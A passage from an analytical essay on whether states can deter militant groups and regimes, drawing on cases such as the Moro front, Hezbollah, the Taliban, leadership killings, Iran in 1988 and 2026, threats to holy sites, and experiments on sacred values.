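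The case is still less clear-cut than Trager and Zagorcheva suggest. A Philippine newspaper reported on 17 September 2001, less than a week after the attacks on the United States, that the front had rejected calls for a holy war against America, so it may already have wanted to end a dangerous relationship. The change was also slower than the 2002 promise implies. A Philippine news headline from October 2003, which they cite themselves, reported that Jemaah Islamiah was still working with the front. Stopping cooperation that is already under way is also compellence, which is usually harder than deterrence, so the result is more impressive if the threats caused it.

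The front may also have simply been striking a bargain. Trager and Zagorcheva say that deterrence resembles a bargain because it combines a threat with an offer, so the two are hard to separate. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the group ended up better off than before anyone threatened it. If it did, the offer alone may explain its restraint. If it only kept what it already had, the threat is the more likely explanation.

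By this measure the break with al-Qaeda looks mostly like coercion. The front gave up useful allies, and in return it stayed off the terrorist list and kept a chance of aid. The aid was partly a reward, since the front did not have it yet. The peace talks are a more doubtful case of coercion. They had begun several years before 2001, and Trager and Zagorcheva say they can only speculate about how much threats helped the talks.

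Events after 2006 look much more like a bargain. In 2014 the front signed a peace accord, agreeing to lay down its arms in exchange for a promise of autonomy, according to ABC News' *Former Muslim rebels lead results in first election* (2026). The deal replaced an older autonomous region with a larger, richer and more powerful one, and provided for the demobilisation of the front's 40,000 fighters. *An historic poll puts peace to the test in the Philippines* (Engelbrecht, 2026) reports that in 2019 the government created an interim regional parliament and reserved slightly more than half the seats for the front. This was far more than the front had in 2001. A movement that gets much of what it fought for has good reason to stop fighting even if nobody threatens it.

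Since then, though, the front has had something to lose. Philippine presidents appointed the members of the interim parliament, and in March 2025 the national government replaced the region's chief minister, Murad Ebrahim, who was also the front's chairman. Murad did not go back to war, and his party ran in the first regional election, in September 2026, winning 30 of the 80 seats. A rival party led by Abdulraof Macacua, the front's former military chief, won 31. On 30 October the new parliament elected Macacua chief minister by 51 votes to 27 for Murad (Asian Journal, *Macacua elected Bangsamoro chief minister as first regular Parliament takes office*, 2026).

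After losing his post, Murad tried to win it back through votes instead of force. He may have expected to lose more by fighting, since a new war would have put the whole region's autonomy at risk. But his restraint would also fit if he was content with what the front had won, or doubted that its members would follow him.

The settlement remains incomplete. Murcia (2026), in *Expert*, reported in October 2026 that about 14,000 of the front's fighters were still waiting for decommissioning and that neither side had signed the final exit agreement. The political scientist Yasmira Moner warned that a process left in this state "can be erased". The delay may help keep the peace for now, because the government can still withhold things from the front, and the front still has fighters. But it also gives each side reason to doubt the other's promises. *Marcos meets MILF leaders to advance peace process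 in BARMM* (Guay, 2026) reports that President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. met the front's leaders in November to discuss how to sustain the peace.

The arrangement did not restrain militants outside it. In May 2017 fighters linked to Islamic State seized the city of Marawi, in the same part of the country, and more than 1,100 people died in the five months it took to defeat them. The Philippine government could not deter these fighters by threatening to withhold autonomy, because that was the Moro Front's goal rather than theirs.

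### Israel and Hezbollah

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, offers an example of a narrower kind of shared interest. In the early 1990s it was fighting to drive the Israeli army and an allied Lebanese militia out of a strip of southern Lebanon. Both sides answered successful attacks on their forces by striking at civilians. A ceasefire understanding of July 1993 was supposed to limit this, but violations grew worse. On 11 April 1996 Israel began a large bombardment called Operation Grapes of Wrath.

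An Israeli general said Operation Grapes of Wrath aimed to "break Hezbollah", but it failed to do so. Some 400,000 Lebanese fled north and Israeli fire killed many civilians, including 102 sheltering in a United Nations compound, yet hundreds of rockets still fell on northern Israel. The fighting ended with an American document of 26 April 1996, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Text Of Israel-Lebanon Cease-fire Understanding* (1996). Under its terms, armed groups in Lebanon would not attack Israel, and Israel and its allies would not fire at Lebanese civilians. ECF's *Israel-Lebanon Understanding Concluding Operation Grapes of Wrath (1996)* points out that neither Israel nor Lebanon officially adopted the document and that it did not mention Hezbollah.

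Trager and Zagorcheva think the understanding worked because Hezbollah could still attack Israeli soldiers inside Lebanon, and so could pursue its main aim without rockets. Firing rockets risked another bombardment, which might turn the Lebanese population against Hezbollah or lead the governments in Beirut and Damascus to rein it in. Trager and Zagorcheva conclude that fear of losing the ability to pursue its cause partly deterred Hezbollah.

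The narrower demand, that Hezbollah stop firing rockets at Israeli towns, was easier to enforce because Hezbollah would give up less by complying. For the same reason, a state that can't deter a group from all violence may still be able to deter it from the worst kind. Suppose the rocket attacks had an expected value of 2 points to Hezbollah's cause, and ambushes of soldiers in Lebanon, which would bring no great reprisal, were worth 1.5. A threatened loss of 1.5 points would not make Hezbollah stop fighting altogether, because it would give up 2 points by stopping. But the threat would be enough to make it switch from rockets to ambushes, because it would give up only half a point by switching.

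Both sides broke the understanding at times. In August and September 1997, more than 100 rockets hit northern Israel and at least ten Lebanese civilians died, according to a 1997 review by the Washington Institute, an American think tank. The Jewish news agency JTA reported that on another occasion Israel killed seven Lebanese civilians and apologised, and Hezbollah responded with rockets that wounded some 16 Israelis. The international group monitoring the ceasefire blamed both sides.

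That exchange suggests that the understanding worked by deterring both sides. Neither side gained territory or money. Each refrained from attacking the other's civilians on condition that the other did the same, and Hezbollah retaliated when Israel broke that condition. The evidence that Hezbollah feared for its cause is weaker, because Syria's influence or concern for Lebanese civilians could have produced the same restraint. The written terms were evidently not enough, since the 1993 understanding had failed. After Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in 2000, Hezbollah had less to gain from attacking, so not all of the quieter years that followed are evidence that the threat worked.

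In an article published in the winter of 2005–06, Trager and Zagorcheva wrote that the understanding had generally limited the conflict "to the present day". In July 2006 Hezbollah kidnapped two Israeli soldiers, and Israel responded much more fiercely than Hezbollah had expected. In terms of the test, Hezbollah had badly underestimated the chance of a heavy reprisal, and a threat does not deter if the other side thinks it is unlikely to be carried out, even if it later is.

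Israel and Hezbollah were both more careful afterwards. Sobelman, in *Learning to Deter*, attributes the following decade without war partly to how carefully they communicated what they were able and willing to do. By the early 2020s this caution was weakening. *The Development of Hezbollah's Deterrence Strategy Toward Israel*, published by the Israeli institute INSS, describes Hezbollah's growing audacity. Hezbollah let Palestinian groups fire rockets from southern Lebanon in 2021 and 2022, and there was an attempted attack at Megiddo Junction, inside Israel, in March 2023. In October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel, Hezbollah began firing across the border, and in 2024 the exchanges grew into another war.

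A new American-mediated agreement followed on 26 June 2026. Xinhua's *Israel strikes "dozens" Hezbollah rockets, launchers in S. Lebanon* (2026) reports that the agreement requires Israel to withdraw in stages, Lebanon's army to deploy and Hezbollah to disarm. This demands much more of Hezbollah than the 1996 understanding, which required it to give up only one way of fighting. Without its weapons, Hezbollah could not easily punish Israel for breaking the deal.

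Israel has also kept striking. On 26 November 2026 its air force hit what the army said were dozens of rockets and launchers at a Hezbollah training camp, and four days later Lebanese media reported more strikes in the south. Arab News' *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut* (2026) called these the latest breach of the ceasefire. Israel may have good military reasons to destroy rockets while it can, but if Hezbollah's leaders expect strikes whether or not they disarm, refusing to disarm adds little to their risk.

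## Threatening the survival of a group or regime

Hezbollah would stop being an army if it gave up its weapons, even if all its fighters survived. Its leaders may fear that more than their own deaths, which would give a state a threat to use against them.

### Why people who will die still protect their organisation

Someone who dies for a movement usually expects it to survive, claim the attack, explain it to the public, perhaps support their family, and carry on the fight they died for. Martha Crenshaw, who later sat on the panel that DARPA asked what terrorists value, argued in *An Organizational Approach to the Analysis of Political Terrorism* (1985) that the minimal goal of any organisation is to survive. Leaders also have private reasons to keep their organisation going, since it gives them their power.

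Threatening to destroy an organisation deters it more if nobody else could take up its cause. In the earlier invented example, the group's cause has a 40 percent chance of winning, and the group expects an attack to add 2 percentage points on average. Suppose the state has a 15 percent chance of destroying the group in reply. If a rival movement would carry on and keep the cause's chances at 30 percent, destroying the group lowers those chances by 10 points. The expected loss is then 1.5 points, less than the 2-point gain, so the group attacks. If nobody would carry on, the cause's chances fall by all 40 points, the expected loss is 6 points, and the group holds back.

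The threat of destruction did not deter the Tamil Tigers, although on this reasoning it should have done so easily. They had crushed rival Tamil armed groups during the 1980s, which left nobody to replace them. In 2009 they fought until the Sri Lankan army had destroyed them and killed their leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, most likely because giving in offered them very little. A threat of destruction works only if the group would survive by complying. The government demanded surrender, which would have ended the organisation about as surely as defeat, and Prabhakaran could hardly have expected to go free.

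Some groups may accept destruction because they think a last stand will inspire others. A group facing extinction can also ally with another instead of changing its behaviour. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that Egypt's success against Islamic Jihad may have been one reason Ayman al-Zawahiri, who came from that group, turned to new targets and joined bin Laden. In the Philippines, the communist New People's Army announced that it would combine forces with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front after Western governments labelled it a terrorist group and froze its assets.

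### Could the Taliban have restrained al-Qaeda?

A group that hides in another country depends on its hosts, and a host government has a regime to lose. The Harvard law professor Heymann, writing soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, suggested this as one possible reason why foreign terrorists had so rarely struck inside the United States. They may have understood that countries such as Syria, Iraq and Iran would shelter them only if they did not provoke American anger against their hosts. Trager and Zagorcheva add that a powerful state will probably retaliate in proportion to the attack. It may therefore deter a well-armed government from sponsoring a very large attack but not from sponsoring small ones.

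The National Academies panel suggested that the Taliban might have restrained al-Qaeda to save their own regime. The United States had warned the Taliban. *Why the Taliban Won't Quit al Qaeda* (Elias, 2021) quotes a May 1999 memo in which Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told diplomats to say, "we will hold the Taliban directly responsible for bin Ladin's actions." In the memo, the United States also reserved the right to retaliate by any means. The Taliban responded with false assurances that they were containing al-Qaeda.

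So the panel's argument depends on whether the Taliban believed that the United States would overthrow them, and they had reasons to doubt it. Trager and Zagorcheva cite a count of 2,400 terrorist incidents against American targets between 1983 and 1998, to which the United States responded with military force three times. The United States did not strike back after al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer *Cole* in October 2000 and killed 17 sailors. Given this record, a Taliban leader could reasonably have expected a few cruise missiles, like those that hit camps in Afghanistan in 1998.

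Elias gives several reasons why the Taliban may have accepted the risk anyway. Al-Qaeda ran training camps, vetted foreign fighters (many of whom turned out to be spies) and kept them from joining the Taliban's rivals. Its help also made the Taliban less dependent on Pakistan, whose intelligence officials supported and bullied them. Abandoning a Muslim ally under American pressure would have damaged the Taliban's reputation for uncompromising faith. Bin Laden wrote in a 1999 letter that people who run their foreign relations on "earthly interests" could not understand the position of Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader. He had a motive to praise a host he needed, so the letter is weak evidence about Mullah Omar's thinking.

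The stronger evidence against the panel's argument comes from the weeks after the attacks. President Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders or share their fate, and this time the threat of invasion was easy to believe. The Taliban refused and lost Kabul within two months. But this was public compellence, and quietly telling a guest not to attack anyone is much easier than handing him to his enemies. The Taliban may also have doubted that surrendering him would save them.

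The Taliban may not have been able to restrain al-Qaeda. The political scientist John Mueller, quoted by Maclean's, describes them as reluctant hosts who had nothing to do with the attacks of 2001 and felt betrayed when al-Qaeda repeatedly broke its agreements not to incite violence abroad. If he is right, a believable threat would have given the Taliban a reason to supervise al-Qaeda more closely, but they might still have lacked the means to do so. Elias thinks later Taliban leaders feared that al-Qaeda, if rejected, might use its military skills against them.

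Mueller predicted that a restored Taliban regime would be highly unlikely to host groups that might provoke another invasion. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, and in July 2022 an American drone killed al-Zawahiri, by then al-Qaeda's leader, in a house in the city. The Taliban were therefore still willing to host him, but they might not have let him plan an attack on the United States from Kabul, which is what a threat to their regime would most need to prevent. The panel's argument remains plausible for a very large attack, if the hosts learn of it in time, but nobody has shown that it is true.

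### Keeping al-Qaeda from using a nuclear weapon

The National Academies panel made the same argument about al-Qaeda itself, suggesting that its leaders might have "bided" their time if they had expected an attack to cripple and disperse their organisation. That would have been temporary deterrence, in which a group holds back only while it builds strength for a larger attack. Trager and Zagorcheva think such pauses are unlikely to last very long, because a group's enemies are more likely to discover its preparations the longer they continue. They also warn that a lull can make a state complacent.

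Two articles from 2005 examined whether a threat to the organisation could at least prevent the worst kind of attack. In *Can al Qaeda Be Deterred from Using Nuclear Weapons?*, Lewis Dunn, a former American arms-control official, argued that the leaders might come to see nuclear use as bad for their goals, because it could bring a much heavier American response and turn Muslims against them. Dunn also wanted to influence the people whose help al-Qaeda would need to get a weapon, who might be less drawn to martyrdom. He returned to the subject in *Deterrence Today* (2007).

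In *Deterring Terrorists*, Daniel Whiteneck of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, put more weight on al-Qaeda's supporters. The movement could not rebuild without money, recruits and places to hide. Whiteneck therefore proposed warning that if al-Qaeda attacked with weapons of mass destruction, the United States would extend its retaliation to the networks that sustained the movement. Its leaders would then risk the future of the whole movement by launching such an attack.

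A state that is already using part of its power to destroy a group, as the United States was with al-Qaeda, can still threaten to use the rest. If al-Qaeda's leaders saw a 50 percent chance of the organisation surviving the existing campaign, but only a 5 percent chance if they carried out a nuclear attack, they had 45 percentage points to lose by attacking. Both proposals depend on such a gap. Attacking the group's supporters in advance narrows it, so a government that wants to deter nuclear use has a reason to hold back some of its power even against an enemy it hates.

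The absence of such an attack does not prove that either author was right. Jamestown Foundation's *Three Explanations for al-Qaeda's Lack of a CBRN Attack* finds that disruption of al-Qaeda's efforts does not seem enough to explain why the group had not used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, given its success with other attacks. It treats fear of massive retaliation as an intriguing possibility that raises more questions than it answers. Al-Qaeda had wanted these weapons partly as a deterrent, which suggests that its leaders thought about retaliation and wanted to prevent it, though the prospect of retaliation did not stop them from ordering the attacks of 2001.

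### What happens when states kill leaders

States do more than threaten armed organisations. They often kill or capture the leaders, and three statistical studies ask whether the organisations then collapse.

Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) covers 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a terrorist group lost a leader. About 53 percent of the groups that lost leaders eventually collapsed, against about 70 percent of the groups that did not. Large, old and religious groups were the hardest to break. The comparison is imperfect because governments go after the leaders of groups that worry them, which tend to be the strong ones and might have lasted longer anyway.

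Patrick Johnston dealt with this problem in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) by comparing successful attempts to remove insurgent leaders with failed ones. Whether a bomb hits or narrowly misses is partly luck, so the two sets of groups should be more alike. Across 118 attempts, governments were roughly 30 percentage points more likely to win the war after a success than after a failure. Violence also tended to fall more after a success.

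Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) looked at how long 207 groups survived between 1970 and 2008. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that did not. The effect shrank by about half over the first ten years and had more or less disappeared after twenty. Price also found religious groups easier to destroy in this way than nationalist ones, which is hard to reconcile with Jordan's result. The studies cover different groups and measure success differently, so an analyst should not rely heavily on either finding about religion.

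None of this is direct evidence about deterrence. A group that falls apart because nobody competent is left to run it is weaker, but it may still want to attack as much as before. Deterrence would show up as restraint among leaders who expect to stay alive if they hold back. Johnston's data on failed attempts are suggestive. A leader who has just escaped a bomb has good reason to fear another, so if fear were the main cause, violence should fall about as much after a failed attempt as after a successful one. It fell more after successful attempts, so removing the leader probably mattered more than frightening him, although a successful attempt also frightens the successor.

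Leaders take precautions against being killed. In March 2004 Israel killed Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, and less than four weeks later it killed his successor in Gaza, Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi. Hamas then kept the next leader's name secret. Its leaders evidently wanted to live, but secrecy let them protect themselves without giving up violence.

### House demolitions and the ban on collective punishment

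Effi Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor came closer to testing deterrence in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (2015), a study of Israeli house demolitions during the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000. The Israeli army demolished the family homes of suicide bombers and of people who had organised attacks. It also destroyed houses because of their location, regardless of who owned them, which the study calls precautionary demolitions. The study matched both kinds of demolition, month by month, with the home districts of suicide attackers.

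A one-standard-deviation increase in punitive demolitions, a fairly typical rise for the period, reduced the number of suicide attackers from a district by 11.7 percent, while the same relative increase in precautionary demolitions raised it by 48.7 percent. The reduction was short-lived and mostly local.

A suicide bomber is already dead when soldiers demolish the family's home, so the demolition cannot prevent another attack by the same person. If attacks then fall, the most likely reason is that others have thought about their own families, or that their families have intervened. This makes the study better evidence of deterrence than the research on leaders. But the demolitions threatened a family's home, so the result is weak evidence about whether a movement would hold back to save itself.

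Precautionary demolitions had the opposite effect, which fits the argument about restraint. If a family can lose its house whatever its members do, the threat of demolition gives it no reason to keep them from joining an attack, and a demolition gives it a new grievance. In 2005 an Israeli military committee concluded that even punitive demolitions caused hatred that outweighed any deterrence they achieved, and the army largely stopped them until 2014. The committee and the study may both be right, since hatred can build up for years after a brief fall in attacks.

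Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids punishing protected civilians for offences they did not personally commit, and it bans collective penalties whatever their effect. Israel's Supreme Court has repeatedly allowed punitive house demolitions on the ground that they deter and do not punish. Human rights organisations and many international lawyers reject this reasoning because the people who lose the house have usually not been convicted of anything. The same rule limits Whiteneck's proposal. A state may prosecute someone who knowingly paid for a nuclear attack, but it may not threaten a town for sympathising with the attackers. Trager and Zagorcheva decline to explore threats to families and communities, except to say that such threats could easily win support for the terrorists' cause.

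### Iran in 1988

A government has more to lose than an underground movement, so a regime with a reputation for fanaticism is a useful comparison. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. By the summer of 1982 Iran had recovered most of its territory, but Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, continued the war, hoping to overthrow Saddam Hussein. His government celebrated martyrdom and sent waves of volunteers against Iraqi positions. On 18 July 1988, Iran accepted a United Nations resolution calling for a ceasefire and a return to the border, a decision Khomeini said was more deadly to him than poison.

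Historians have offered several explanations, and they fit together reasonably well.

- Iran was losing on the ground. In April 1988 Iraq recaptured the Faw peninsula in about two days, and it won further battles in May and June.
- Iraqi missiles had hit Tehran that spring. Iraq had used chemical weapons at the front, and many people feared it would fire them at cities.
- The United States seemed to be entering the war. Its navy sank or damaged several Iranian ships in April, and on 3 July the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The United States called this a mistake, but some Iranian leaders took it for a warning.
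- Money and volunteers were running out.

Khomeini did not fully explain his decision at the time. In 2006 the former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani released a letter that Khomeini had written to officials shortly before the announcement. It cited a report from the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, who saw no prospect of victory for five years and wanted large numbers of tanks and aircraft, and even nuclear weapons. Officials had also told Khomeini that the state could not pay for this. The letter supports the military and economic explanations best. Rafsanjani released it selectively and had political reasons for doing so, since it put much of the responsibility on the commander, but its contents may still be accurate.

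Six months earlier, in January 1988, Khomeini had ruled that Islamic government took precedence over other religious obligations, including prayer, fasting and pilgrimage. Someone who believes that can give up a holy war to save the state without abandoning his faith, as Khomeini did when he dropped his aim of overthrowing Saddam.

Khomeini could accept the ceasefire because the republic would survive it. Iraq had long been willing to end the war, and the resolution did not ask Iran to change its government. The case shows that a leader who had accepted enormous numbers of deaths could still back down when continuing the war looked worse for his state than stopping. This was compellence, not deterrence. The case also does not establish that Khomeini thought the regime was about to fall, since he may only have concluded that the war had become pointless.

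### Iran in 2026

Under Khomeini's successor, Ali Khamenei, Iran was bombed by Israel for twelve days in June 2025, and the United States joined in, striking nuclear sites. Iran responded to the American strikes with one missile attack, on the Al Udeid air base in Qatar. In December, protests over prices and the falling currency spread across Iran, and the government suppressed them with great violence in January 2026. President Trump publicly supported the protesters. Also in January, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a quick raid. *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* argues that the raid's success made Trump think limited force could quickly transform a hostile country.

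American and Iranian officials were negotiating when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. An Israeli air strike killed Khamenei in Tehran that day. Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, indicated that they wanted regime change and urged Iranians to take over their government. By one estimate, the strikes went on to kill around 50 officials, including Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, on 17 March.

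The regime replaced its dead leaders quickly. An interim council took over the day after Khamenei's death, and on 8 March his son Mojtaba became supreme leader. This roughly fits Price's results for groups more than twenty years old. However, a state with an army and a constitution is not a terrorist group, and the studies of leaders do not cover governments.

Khamenei's death also gave the regime a martyr, which is what Iranian state-affiliated media called him from the start. His funeral lasted from 3 to 9 July and ended with his burial at the shrine of Imam Reza in Mashhad, one of the holiest places in Shia Islam. Fars, a news agency tied to the Revolutionary Guards, claimed that more than 41 million people took part, which others dispute. Al Jazeera put the number in Tehran at 12 million. Funeral crowds are a poor measure of support in a country where the state had shot protesters six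 months earlier, and some Iranians abroad celebrated his death. Even so, Khamenei was 86, so a threat to kill him put at most a few years of life at risk, and carrying it out gave him an honoured death.

Iran went beyond its earlier token retaliation, attacking American and allied positions in several Gulf states and restricting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's exports of oil and liquefied natural gas. The price of oil rose from $60–70 a barrel to a peak of almost $140. Counts of the dead in Iran range from about 3,400 to more than 7,600.

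Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April, but the talks kept stalling. Iran wanted its frozen money, compensation, an end to the American naval blockade and guarantees against future strikes. The United States wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium, and later considered accepting a temporary halt. In June the two governments signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to reach a full settlement. The blockade was to end, the strait was to reopen and Iran was to receive a $300 billion reconstruction package, but the memorandum left the future of the nuclear programme open. Within days Iran was again restricting shipping, and both sides continued military operations.

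Iranian authorities said American forces had attacked 95 places in the southern province of Hormozgan in the ten days to 19 July. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026), published on 21 July, found Iran's position much the same as before the war. Iran still refused to give up enrichment, its missiles or its allied militias, and it now also refused to concede control of the strait. The 60 days ran out in mid-August. On 20 August, the Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* (2026) noted that the war with Iraq had shaped Iran's current leaders, and judged that they would fight before giving in, though time was against them.

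### The debate over a nuclear weapon

The war also bears on a debate inside Iran about whether to build a bomb. Khamenei had declared nuclear weapons forbidden under Islam, and Iranian officials cited his ruling as proof that the country's nuclear programme was peaceful. But in May 2024 his adviser Kamal Kharrazi said that Iran would have to change its nuclear doctrine if its existence were threatened. After the strikes of June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors.

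Killing Khamenei removed the author of the ruling, and his successor is free to reinterpret or replace it. Supporters of a bomb can now argue that being close to one did not prevent an attack on the regime, and that only a finished weapon would. Opponents can argue that Israel's intelligence services, which found and killed much of the leadership, might well detect an attempt to build a weapon and strike before it was ready. Both arguments are about how the regime can survive, but they lead to opposite policies. A threat to the regime may therefore push Iran towards the weapon the threat is meant to prevent, unless Iran's leaders believe they are safer without it.

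### Two readings of the war

One reading is that the threat to the regime failed. The United States and Israel killed the supreme leader and bombed the country for weeks, and Iran still refused their main demands. On this reading, Iran's leaders either value something above survival or regard concessions on enrichment and missiles as a betrayal of the republic's purpose. Sceptics who think fanatics cannot be deterred can also point to the funeral.

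On the other reading, Iran behaved like a regime determined to survive. It limited its responses in 2024 and in June 2025, when restraint might still keep it out of a larger war. It escalated once its enemies had killed its leader and called for its overthrow, because restraint no longer protected it. It then accepted a ceasefire and signed the memorandum when these offered relief. *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* partly supports this reading, since it describes Iran's pursuit of regional influence as a way to protect the regime.

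The second reading explains the timing better. But Chatham House sees the earlier restraint as preparation, with Iran saving its stronger options and studying Israeli and American missile defences. If so, Iran was only temporarily deterred before 2026. Outsiders do not have access to the regime's private deliberations, which would help to settle this.

The comparison with 1988 shows how differently the two choices were set up.

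| | 1988 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Iran had to do | Stop a war it was losing | Give up enrichment and, at times, its form of government |
| What it would keep by complying | The republic and its borders | Uncertain, since its enemies had called for regime change |
| What it could do to the other side | Less and less | Disrupt the world's oil supply |
| What happened | It accepted the ceasefire | It kept its main positions, at least until August |

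Little of what happened in 2026 tests whether threatening a regime can deter it. The main American demand was that Iran end an existing programme, which is compellence and harder to achieve than deterrence. Much of the campaign used force directly rather than as a threat. Once Khamenei was dead, his enemies could no longer offer to spare him, and his successors did not know whether they would be next. The campaign's aims also kept shifting between limiting the nuclear programme, pushing back Iran's allies and replacing the government, so Iran's leaders could not tell which concession would end the attacks. Because the attack came during negotiations, they also had little reason to believe any promise of restraint.

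*Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* dates the change from deterrence to compellence to June 2025. That is probably too late for the nuclear dispute, because the United States had already spent years using sanctions to make Iran cut back work already under way, a slower form of compellence. The long failure of those sanctions is therefore weaker evidence about deterrence than the article suggests.

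A proper test would need a threat tied to an act that Iran had not yet committed, such as assembling a nuclear weapon, and a believable promise to leave the regime in place if Iran refrained. In 2026 Iran faced the threat but had no such promise.

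## Threatening holy places and other things held sacred

If believers would die to protect a shrine, losing it must be worse for them than dying. Threatening the shrine should then deter them when threatening to kill them does not.

Threatening a shrine has one advantage over threatening a cause. A group that expects to lose anyway will hardly worry about a threat to its cause, but it can still lose a shrine that already exists. Someone who values the shrine highly enough might hold back to avoid a small chance of its destruction.

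### Proposals to threaten Mecca and Iranian heritage

In July 2005, a radio host asked Tom Tancredo, a Republican congressman from Colorado, how the United States should respond if terrorists struck several cities with nuclear weapons, according to a Rocky Mountain News report reproduced by the Pluralism Project (2005). Tancredo answered that if extremist Muslims were responsible, "you could take out their holy sites". His office then issued a clarification, which Mother Jones' *Bomb Mecca?* quotes: "I do not advocate this." Despite an international outcry, Tancredo refused to apologise or resign.

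Two years later, as a presidential candidate, Tancredo proposed announcing in advance, as deterrence requires, that a nuclear attack on the United States would bring an attack on Mecca and Medina. He called this "the only thing I can think of that might deter somebody", in remarks that the journalist Antony Loewenstein reproduced on a blog. Media Matters quotes the official American position that the remarks were "just outrageous".

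The proposal is cruel, and it is also seriously flawed as a deterrent. Any small group could trigger retaliation against Mecca and Medina, which are holy to Muslims everywhere, almost none of whom have anything to do with terrorism. A group that wanted a war between Islam and the West would gain a reason to attack, since destroying Mecca would probably start one. Some believers might also doubt that the United States could carry out the threat. The Quran tells how God destroyed an army that had elephants, and Muslim tradition says the army was marching on the Kaaba, the shrine at the centre of Mecca.

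Events in 1979 indicate the likely reaction to threatening a holy place. That November, armed Islamists seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca, and Ayatollah Khomeini suggested on the radio that the United States and Israel were behind it. This was false, but a crowd in Islamabad burned down the American embassy, and two Americans and two Pakistani employees died. The seizure also suggests that extreme devotion does not always make people careful with a holy place.

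President Trump threatened Iranian cultural sites in January 2020, the day after an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, who commanded the foreign operations of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In tweets quoted in WHYY's *Trump says he'll target Iran's cultural sites. That's illegal*, Trump said the United States would hit 52 Iranian sites, some "important to Iran & the Iranian culture", if Iran struck Americans or American assets. Iran's foreign minister replied that hitting cultural sites would be a war crime, and Human Rights Watch agreed in *Trump Threatens War Crimes Against Iran* (2020).

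Trump at first defended the threat, but American officials did not. USIP, an American peace institute, collected their statements, including Defense Secretary Mark Esper's promise on 6 January to "follow the laws of armed conflict". Esper confirmed that this meant not attacking cultural sites. According to Artdaily's *Pentagon rules out striking Iranian cultural sites, contradicting Trump*, an unnamed official said that none of the 52 targets qualified as a cultural site. Trump then backed down.

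On 8 January Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, despite Trump's threat. But his government had already withdrawn the part about cultural sites, so the attack is weak evidence of how Iran would respond to a threat it believed.

In 2026 Trump threatened Iran as a whole, without singling out holy places. In March he said the United States could hit targets that would make it "virtually impossible" to rebuild Iran as a nation (TRT World, *UNESCO raises concern over damage to Iran's heritage sites amid war*, 2026). On 7 April he warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran accepted a deal that included reopening the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian officials urged young people to form human chains around power plants (Mroue, Gambrell and colleagues, *Trump warns a 'whole civilization will die tonight'*, 2026).

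A ceasefire began the next day. Trump later said the warning had helped bring Iran to the negotiating table, according to Arab Times' *Trump Stands by 'Civilization' Threat, Issues Fresh Warnings Over Iran Standoff* (2026). The timing fits his claim, but the United States was also bombing Iran, and Pakistan was mediating. Iranians had reason to fear for their lives and electricity supply as well as their heritage.

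By then the war had damaged more than 120 historical sites and buildings, according to a strongly critical commentary from the International Law Association. One was the Golestan Palace in Tehran, a World Heritage site. Threatening heritage is less effective when bombs are already damaging it.

### Offering money for something sacred

Some of the best evidence on sacred values comes from experiments with offers instead of threats. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

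All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in the study. Some also rejected any trade, however great the benefit to their people. These moral absolutists, as Ginges and colleagues called them, made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and around 80 percent of the refugees.

Each participant read one of three versions of a peace deal, assigned at random. The first required a painful compromise in exchange for peace. The second added a material benefit. In the third, the other side instead gave up something it held sacred, in a way meant to have no practical effect on the deal. Each group took part in two such experiments.

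| Group | Compromise | Added material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | $1 billion a year to Palestine for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year to each family for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
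| Settlers | Give up 99 percent of the West Bank | $1 billion a year to Israel for 100 years | Palestinians give up the refugees' right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the right of return as legitimate, without admitting any refugees | A life free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the land |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | $1 billion a year to Palestine for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
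| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel and settle only in a Palestinian state | A life free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return |

Participants reported how angry or disgusted the deal made them, and how much violent opposition to it they would support or expect from their own side. Refugees also said whether they would feel joy at hearing of a suicide attack.

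Material benefits reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect. Absolutists, however, became angrier and more supportive of violence when the deal included money or safety.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. The odds of intense anger and disgust fell by nearly half among students, as did the odds of joy at a suicide attack among refugees. Among settlers, the odds of strong support for violence fell by three quarters. Greater trust in the deal probably does not explain the change, because participants did not become noticeably more confident that it would work.

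In two of the experiments, the added benefit was freedom from violence, and these deals also backfired. They come fairly close to a threat, because an offer to end violence implies that it will otherwise continue.

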